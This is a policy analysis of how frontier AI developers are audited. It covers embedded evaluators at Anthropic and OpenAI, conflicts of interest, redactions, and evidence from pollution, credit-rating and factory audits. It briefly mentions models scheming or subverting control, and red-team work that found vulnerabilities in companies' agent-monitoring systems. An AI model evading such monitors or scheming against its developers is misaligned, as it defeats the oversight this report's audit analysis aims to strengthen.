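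| White House accord; voluntary | Six companies | No date for finishing | Company | Not defined | Nothing specified in the published deadlines | No legal penalty |

### Why a yearly audit is not a release gate

Suppose the Illinois law applies to a developer that promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before launching it. An auditor reviews the company in March 2028 and finds that it has kept all its promises. In May, the company is short of time and releases a new model without the test. The auditor discovers this at the next audit, in March 2029, and the company publishes a redacted report in April, when people have been using the model for 11 months.

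The auditor did everything the Act requires. But no one had to ask for the auditor's approval in May, and the auditor had written the favourable March report on the company before the model was built. When the company released the model, it did have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could truthfully have said that none were.

Audits every six months would shorten the delay between a model's launch and its audit, but the launch could still come first. The federal draft would come closer to requiring an audit before launch, because its auditors would monitor developers between reports and the center could order an extra audit after a substantial change to a model. However, no clause would require developers to wait for the result before launching.

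A yearly audit can still affect releases indirectly, because a manager who expects an auditor to read the records later has a reason to run the tests. The Illinois Act also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promised there to obtain an outside evaluator's approval before each launch could be penalised for launching without it. But the company has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and explain the change, so it could drop the promise and release the model before telling the public.

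## How are auditors of frontier AI tied to the companies they examine?

Most of the laws and pledges that call for a private audit let the developer choose its auditor. Few organisations can do the work, so the same evaluators and developers deal with each other repeatedly. Evaluators use the developers' models for free, sometimes work in their offices and have friends among their staff. Any of these ties could influence a finding, but influence is documented only when someone can point to a part of an audit that changed because of the tie. Otherwise there is only an opportunity for influence, which is still a reason for caution when readers can't check the auditor's work.

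### Money and free computing

Donations pay for most of METR's work, and METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED), several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little by advising the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* page lists around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. With this funding, METR could keep operating after a dispute with any one developer.

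METR accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. Somebody has to pay for running the tests, and a developer can provide the computing most cheaply. But if a developer withdrew free access, METR's other research would also become more expensive. So far, this only gives developers an opportunity to influence METR.

Donors can have ties to the industry too. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule on METR's website does not mention former employees or investors, who may also gain when a developer does well. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the foundation at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.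 An informed observer would want to know about this link, although it is old and indirect and does not show that anybody influenced METR's work.

Transluce, a non-profit that found that models answered AI lab staff more cautiously, began a six-week pilot inside OpenAI in December 2026. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing and supplies devices and temporary desks.

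Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, has closer commercial ties. It is a company with investors, and its assessment at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its owners may still want to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. Under the Illinois law's definition of independence, a stake like that would disqualify Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but not OpenAI.

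*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that it hardly needs the fee, but it has more at stake in the partnership the two companies announced in December 2025, under which it helps large businesses adopt Anthropic's models. A damaging report on Anthropic could hurt Accenture's sales.

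### Who decides whether there is a next time?

METR could replace a donor, but only Anthropic can give it inside access to the company. METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships with companies shaped its Frontier Risk Report, including the companies' option to leave silently and how hard METR pushed back on redactions. METR made these concessions about process even though no company was paying it, and they affected what readers could learn.

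Developers also decide how much an evaluator may examine and for how long. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security screening is reasonable when people will handle unreleased models, but it would also let a company keep out a researcher who had criticised it. Nobody has reported that happening here. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which should let readers judge whether the scope was too narrow.

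Companies can also influence audits through the timing of publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay protects everyone when the finding is a way to switch off a company's monitoring, but mostly helps the company prepare its reply when the finding is that it skipped a test.

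### Friends, former colleagues and shares

Some ties are personal. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges points out that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and concludes that METR would probably have to turn down work on Anthropic if it followed accountants' rules.

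That conclusion is stronger than the disclosure supports, because METR did not say that the people with these friendships judged Anthropic. A large accounting firm would assign someone else to the job, but METR has fewer people to choose from because it is small and its staff share a building and a social circle. No effect of the friendships on METR's findings has been documented.

Evaluators also bring loyalties and habits from earlier jobs. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Such experience helps an evaluator know where to look, and a former employee may be harsher than a stranger. Past employment becomes a bigger problem when the evaluator still owns shares in the company. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators can sell their shares, but operational independence is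 harder to achieve for those who work at the company's desks and use its equipment and free computing.

Apollo Research has previously worked with OpenAI, the company it is examining. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this joint work, which included tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. If OpenAI adopted something from the joint work, Apollo could end up judging a method it helped develop, though it may also understand that method better than any other outsider.

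### The two arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own with four assessors on 16 November.

Anthropic gave a six-member METR team equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR staff had already been working at the company since 12 August on a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over 11 weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving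 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI divided the work by subject. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's internal tests can detect deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will look for misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

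| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes in | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; METR and Goodfire on separate projects |
| What they see | Internal tools, company data and staff | Agreed models, training records, tests and monitoring systems; some staff |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies computing, equipment and workspace | METR takes no money from AI companies; Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing and workspace |
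| Who can redact | Anthropic can remove non-public information but cannot veto the report | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays |
| What the assessor can do in a dispute | Tell readers that redactions affected the findings | Tell readers; Transluce can also appeal to executives and a board committee |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

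Some of the limits on what Transluce can publish matter more than its lack of access to Slack. Transluce is allowed to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but not to publish results about it. The public could therefore read a reassuring report on released models without learning of worrying results about a stronger internal one. OpenAI must let Transluce give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so somebody outside management will see them.

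Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, which it calls independent. However, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A director on both boards might still support an assessor against management, but Transluce would be appealing to people who share responsibility for the company, and it has no outside authority to turn to if they reject the appeal.

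### Are embedded assessors like bank examiners?

Amodei cited banking as a precedent because regulators sometimes station supervisors inside large banks. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Like these supervisors, auditors embedded in AI companies sit among the staff, read internal records and learn things that an annual visit would not reveal.

METR has far less power than an American bank examiner, who works for a public body such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The law entitles the examiner to inspect the bank's books and question its officers, and the bank cannot make the examiner leave. If the bank is acting dangerously, the agency can order it to stop, fine it or remove executives. METR can only report what it finds. Gyges correctly argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

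Banks also fund the Comptroller's office through fees, so money makes less difference than one might expect. But a bank has to pay those fees whatever its examiners conclude. It can sometimes move to another regulator by changing its charter, but it needs official approval and will still have an examiner afterwards. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that METR can publish and Anthropic cannot stop it. This gives METR one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally secret.

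Anthropic reduced that advantage by redacting most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment, the first major report under the new access. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. This is a documented case of the company's rights changing what the public could read.

A parliamentary committee in Britain then asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White described the material as highly commercially sensitive but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". A banking regulator would already have such evidence, because its own examiners would have collected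 it.

### How METR and Anthropic changed each other's text

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that the auditor and the company influence each other. Anthropic had argued, mainly from its survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent.

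Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue with how the report presented its evidence.

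METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes METR's exchanges with Anthropic during the review. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions, an original that judged Anthropic's report as it stood that day and an update that judged the report as METR expected it to read after Anthropic had made corrections.

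METR's original version reported that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. Because Anthropic was expected to correct the result, METR dropped this issue and a minor one from the updated version. The new summary says that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence. Both statements are accurate because they describe different texts, but the updated summary makes Anthropic look more careful than it had been.

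The outside review also led Anthropic to correct its document. METR's main criticism, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, appeared in both versions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research.

METR limited the damage from the updated version by publishing both versions with an account of the differences and recommending that people read the original. The updated version mentions the missing answer in a footnote and an appendix, so a careful reader of either version can find it. But both versions came after seven weeks of discussion, so readers cannot tell whether the March list contained objections that Anthropic had already persuaded METR to drop.

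Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, under a process that METR called a pilot. It did not use the veto and made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none appeared. The veto therefore gave Anthropic only an opportunity for influence in this case. A veto would be more worrying in an agreement that kept the review's existence secret, because the public would then see only the reviews that companies allowed to be published.

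By October, METR no longer faced the threat of a veto and had far more access, but it had to leave out much more evidence. The greater access and the omissions are probably connected, because the more an evaluator learns about how a company trains its models, the more of the evidence the company will want to hide from competitors.

### What closeness makes possible

An evaluator who avoided close ties to a company would have much less to report. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using remote access and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but did not have enough hard tasks ready to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, and the information from Anthropic supported its view that progress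 was roughly on trend. METR could say little about how Anthropic used the model or whether staff would notice if the model misbehaved.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that external evaluators need to work inside the companies whose models they test. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, and an outsider who receives only a finished model can't examine either.

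Apollo would benefit from more demand for embedded evaluators, but other evidence supports its argument. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Evaluators without inside access could not have tested these systems, and the companies learned of weaknesses they might otherwise have missed.

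Auditors with access to private material can also correct what a company tells the public. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", an objection that someone with only the public report would have had no reason to raise.

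These cases are a good argument for giving evaluators inside access, but they don't show that the company needs to choose the evaluators, approve the staff they talk to or decide what they may publish. Bank examiners get inside access without most of those conditions. Almost any arrangement would need some protection for trade secrets, but developers currently decide how much of the evidence is secret.

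### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from its staff, so they also depend on how safe staff feel talking to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

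The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still share something the company had not approved, and a company could enforce a real rule more strictly against people who had annoyed it. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what the researchers shared and how OpenAI treated similar breaches. Either account could make other employees more careful. Those who believe Korbak have reason to think they could lose their jobs for talking to METR in the wrong way, while those who believe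 OpenAI have still seen how seriously it takes a mistake with sensitive information. Nobody has documented a case in which an employee has since kept something from an evaluator, but this would be very hard to detect.

OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors, announced five weeks later, give little protection to employees who want to share information that is awkward for the company. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Apollo also may not publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

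What employees say is worth confirming, since they can be wrong about events they only heard about. But suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days in October. If Apollo's agreed access includes the logs, it can check them and publish the finding without naming anyone. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the account, and if only three people knew about the gap, the question could let managers work out who had talked.

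## Does being chosen and paid by the company change what auditors report?

No published study has measured whether an AI developer's choice of auditor, or the fee it pays, changes what the auditor reports, because frontier audits are too few and too recent. In other industries, companies have chosen and paid their own inspectors for decades, and researchers have compared their reports with those of inspectors hired in other ways. The best evidence comes from Indian factories, where auditors often reported illegal pollution as legal until researchers changed how the auditors were hired, paid and checked. The evidence on accountants, who can lose a lot if a bad audit comes to light, is much more mixed.

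### What an honest report costs the auditor

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a fault and report it. An incompetent auditor fails to discover the fault, while one who depends on the company may find it but keep quiet or make it sound trivial.

A client is often worth more to an auditor than one year's fee suggests. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains DeAngelo's reasoning. An audit costs less to perform once the auditor knows the client, so firms bid below cost for the first year and expect to make the money back later. A client that leaves early takes those later profits with it, so it can pressure the auditor by threatening to leave. But the auditor's other clients may leave too if they learn that it covered something up.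 DeAngelo treated the profits from all these clients as a kind of deposit that the auditor loses if it is caught cheating. A large firm has more of these profits to lose, so it should be harder to pressure.

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer skipped an important safety test. The auditor expects to earn $10 million in profit from this developer over the next few years. Reporting the finding plainly would create a 40 per cent chance of losing that work, so it would cost $4 million on average. The auditor could instead describe the missing test as a minor gap in the records. Somebody might expose this, with a 5 per cent chance, and lawsuits and lost clients would then cost the auditor $30 million, so this option would cost $1.5 million on average. An auditor that cared only about money would soften the finding and expect to be $2.5 million better off.

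The result depends on the chance of exposure and the size of the penalty. With the same penalty, the auditor would do better financially by reporting honestly once the chance of exposure rose above about 13 per cent. A bigger firm that stood to lose $100 million would also do better by reporting honestly, because a 5 per cent chance of that loss costs $5 million on average.

DeAngelo's argument has weak points. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall as they get to know a client, and they thought the link was vague between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a fault. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) point out that a firm may not need any one client, but the partner in charge of that client's audit may need it badly. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in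 the world when it approved Enron's accounts. Moore and colleagues say research on whether larger firms resist pressure better is inconclusive. But they cite studies showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so auditors do risk losing work by writing one.

### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

The auditor in this example is deliberately corrupt. Moore and colleagues think this is the exception, and that most professionals who slant their conclusions do not realise it. They call the process "moral seduction", a gradual build-up of pressures on people who still believe they are impartial.

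Psychological research has found that people with a stake in the answer notice the facts that favour the conclusion they want, and examine an awkward fact they can't ignore more critically than a welcome one. An auditor who hopes to keep a client might accept a reassuring test result at once but ask for three more checks on a worrying one. Each check could be reasonable, and the auditor could honestly defend it.

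The type of work can make this worse. People are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, and financial auditors mostly approve or reject accounts that the client has drawn up. An AI evaluator who reviews a developer's own risk report is in a similar position. An evaluator who runs new tests and writes the first account of the results has fewer ready-made conclusions to approve.

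Small concessions can also grow. Moore and colleagues offer a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, which is plausible, though they do not show that it happened. In the first year, an auditor allows a barely permissible accounting practice. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would raise the question of why the auditor had not objected before. By the third year the accounts clearly break the rules, and by the fourth the auditor and client are working together to hide what happened in earlier years.

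Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people believe their own slanted judgements. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that a connection with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' public statements matched their private judgements, which suggests that they were not just saying what suited their side.

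If the bias is mostly unconscious, large fines will reduce it less than DeAngelo's calculation implies, because people who think they are being fair see no reason to change. Looking only for direct evidence, such as an incriminating email, would also be a mistake. When American regulators held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, accounting firms' lobbyists replied that there was no evidence that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues compare this to asking for proof that smoking caused one particular patient's lung cancer.

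They acknowledge a gap in their evidence, though. Much of the psychological evidence comes from experiments, and in 2006 they had only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire auditors made real audits worse.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Seven years later, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provided much more direct evidence. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent the results to the regulator.

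The scheme already had several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. Even so, the regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors had apparently not taken all the measurements they reported.

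The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of in advance | Unannounced, for a random 20 per cent of readings |
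| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit and at the same chimney or drain. Near the end of the second year, they also measured pollution at a sample of plants that were under the old rules. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the college staff's measurements.

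Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the second team found that only 41 per cent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73 per cent falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 per cent of the second team's. An auditor who invents a reading has a good reason to choose one in that range, because a very low reading might attract attention.

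Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported about 85 per cent of readings as legal, while the second team found that about 56 per cent were. The new rules made false reports much rarer, cutting this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. However, a comparison that accounted for both the choice of firm and actual pollution was less precise, and its result could have been due to chance.

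About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was prepared to act on them, but it kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up.

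### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, payment from a central fund, the higher fee and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when the bonus for accuracy began a year later. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised it separately.

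They argue that each part depended on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat checks. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or hand some of the money back to the plant. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid too little to cover the measurements, even honest ones could not afford to do the work properly.

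DeAngelo's calculation supports the same conclusion. Random assignment removes the $4 million cost of honesty in the invented example, because the auditor can no longer lose the client by reporting the missing test. Repeat checks instead raise the expected cost of softening a finding. If a second team redid one audit in five and always caught a softened finding, the chance of exposure would be at least 20 per cent and softening would cost at least $6 million on average. Since that is more than $4 million, checks alone would make honesty more profitable, even if the developer still chose the auditor. The Gujarat experiment cannot confirm this, because no group of plants had checks alone.

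The result is therefore strong evidence that the old system produced false reports and that a different system produced far fewer, but it is weaker evidence that changing only who pays would reduce them. The study also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

### When bond issuers began to pay

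Researchers have studied the effect of payment in credit ratings, which judge how likely a company or government is to repay its bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used a natural experiment from the 1970s, meaning a comparison that events happened to create. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers.

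The researchers compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy could not explain the change, since both agencies were rating the same bonds.

Jiang and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, enough to lower the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point. The rise was limited to bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees were influencing S&P.

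But the higher ratings could partly reflect better information. Agreement with Moody's does not show which ratings were right, because issuers were already paying Moody's. A better test is whether the ratings predicted which companies would fail to repay. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default after issuers started paying them, relative to agencies that investors paid.

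Both findings could be true, since an agency might learn more from a paying client and also rate it more generously. Ratings changed when the payer changed in 1974, but this doesn't establish that they became less accurate.

Other payers also have interests. An investor who has bet on a company's success wants a good rating, and one who has bet against it wants a bad one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes at least three occasions on which Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of the investor-paid agency EJR, learned which way a client had bet. This does not prove that any rating changed as a result, but it means that having someone other than the examined company pay may only give that payer an opportunity to influence the result.

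### Who pays for factory inspections

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and other violations. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

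The researchers compared audits of the same factory, controlling for factors such as the year and the number of auditors. Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They reported 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before. This is consistent with the concern that familiarity makes auditors more lenient, though a returning auditor may also look for the same things as last time.

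These effects are real but modest, and other features of the team mattered about as much. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses would report about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two. Teams with both men and women reported 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams. If a brand paid for every audit itself but sent poorly trained auditors, the poor training could easily cancel the benefit of paying.

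The study is much larger than the Gujarat experiment but less conclusive. Nobody assigned the payer at random, although the brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base this on a factory's record. No second team counted the violations that auditors had missed. Fewer reported violations could therefore mean a more lenient auditor or a better factory, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured.

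All the audits came from one company, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a factory can shop around for the most lenient auditor. Plants in Gujarat could do this, and the distortion there was far larger. Choosing the auditor may therefore affect reports more than paying the auditor does. But the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure, including how likely auditors were to get into trouble for a false report.

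Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed studies of outside monitors in several industries. They found that monitors tend to be more lenient when the company they examine pays them directly. Monitors also tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the company, could sell it other services, face more competition or have less training.

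### Do consulting fees buy silence?

Many studies of accountants look at the extra money an auditor earns by selling a client other services, such as tax advice or consulting. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66 per cent of the major accounting firms' revenue. If money biases auditors' judgement, clients who buy a lot of consulting should get more lenient audits.

Researchers often test this with going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not be able to stay in business. Managers dislike these warnings because they can frighten lenders and investors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between auditors' willingness to issue these warnings and their consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. They think auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed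 the benefits of pleasing the client.

*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also reports no link between consulting fees and auditors' warnings among manufacturers in financial trouble. Companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to get a warning. This could be because auditors charge more for risky clients that need extra work, so it does not show that higher fees make auditors more willing to issue warnings.

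However, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors issued fewer going-concern opinions to distressed clients that bought more non-audit services. Moore and colleagues list further studies on both sides of the debate over consulting fees. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that going-concern opinions and similar measures are too crude to detect a real loss of quality, which could explain some null results.

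The null results are also limited because the studies compare clients that pay their auditor a lot with clients that pay less. If being chosen and paid by the client made every auditor slightly too lenient, this comparison would not detect it. The Gujarat experiment could detect such a bias because it included plants that did not choose or pay their auditors.

Cheating on a going-concern opinion is also unusually risky for an auditor. If the company collapses a few months after a clean report, everybody can see that the auditor gave no warning, and investors who lost money have a reason to sue. In DeAngelo's terms, the auditor is likely to be exposed and has much to lose. Auditors may report honestly on going concern and still give in to clients on questions that nobody is likely to check.

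The accounting research is evidence against the simplest worry about client-paid auditors, that they will always say what the client wants. Strong penalties and a visible test of the auditor's judgement can make honesty the safer choice.

### PIP and its certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in many countries and filled a large share of them with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. To sell the implants in the EU, PIP needed a notified body to assess its quality system. It chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to do this.

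TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It did not inspect the implants or PIP's business records, which might have shown what silicone the company was buying. PIP's staff hid the unapproved material before the visits. Inspectors from the French medicines regulator found it in March 2010, after doctors reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

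TÜV Rheinland may have done roughly what it thought the rules required, although it might also have lost the client to a less strict competitor if it had arrived without warning and cut open implants. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not generally oblige a notified body to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It had to do more only if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

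One case cannot settle which explanation is right, because there is no comparable company whose certifier was chosen by someone else. Comparing the certifier with the regulator does not settle it either, because the regulator's inspectors were independent of PIP's fees and also had reports of ruptures to guide their search. PIP is famous because its certificate turned out to be worthless. Companies whose paid certifiers found a problem and made them fix it get little attention, so the scandal does not show how often certifiers fail.

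The case does show how a company can defeat an inspection without the inspector's help. PIP knew when inspectors would visit and controlled what they saw. A certifier with no financial interest in PIP could have made the same mistake by following the same routine. EU rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers. But surprise may help less in ordinary inspections than it would have with PIP. Short and colleagues found only slightly more violations in unannounced factory audits than in announced ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

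### How much of this applies to AI?

DeAngelo's calculation also applies to any AI auditor that wants to be hired again, but the result changes because the auditor has few clients. Suppose an auditor has six developers as clients, each worth $10 million in future profit. If it softened a finding, was exposed and lost all six, it would lose $60 million. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss is $3 million, which is less than the $4 million cost of honesty. An accounting firm with 100 such clients would risk $1 billion, an expected loss of $50 million, so it would do better to report the finding.

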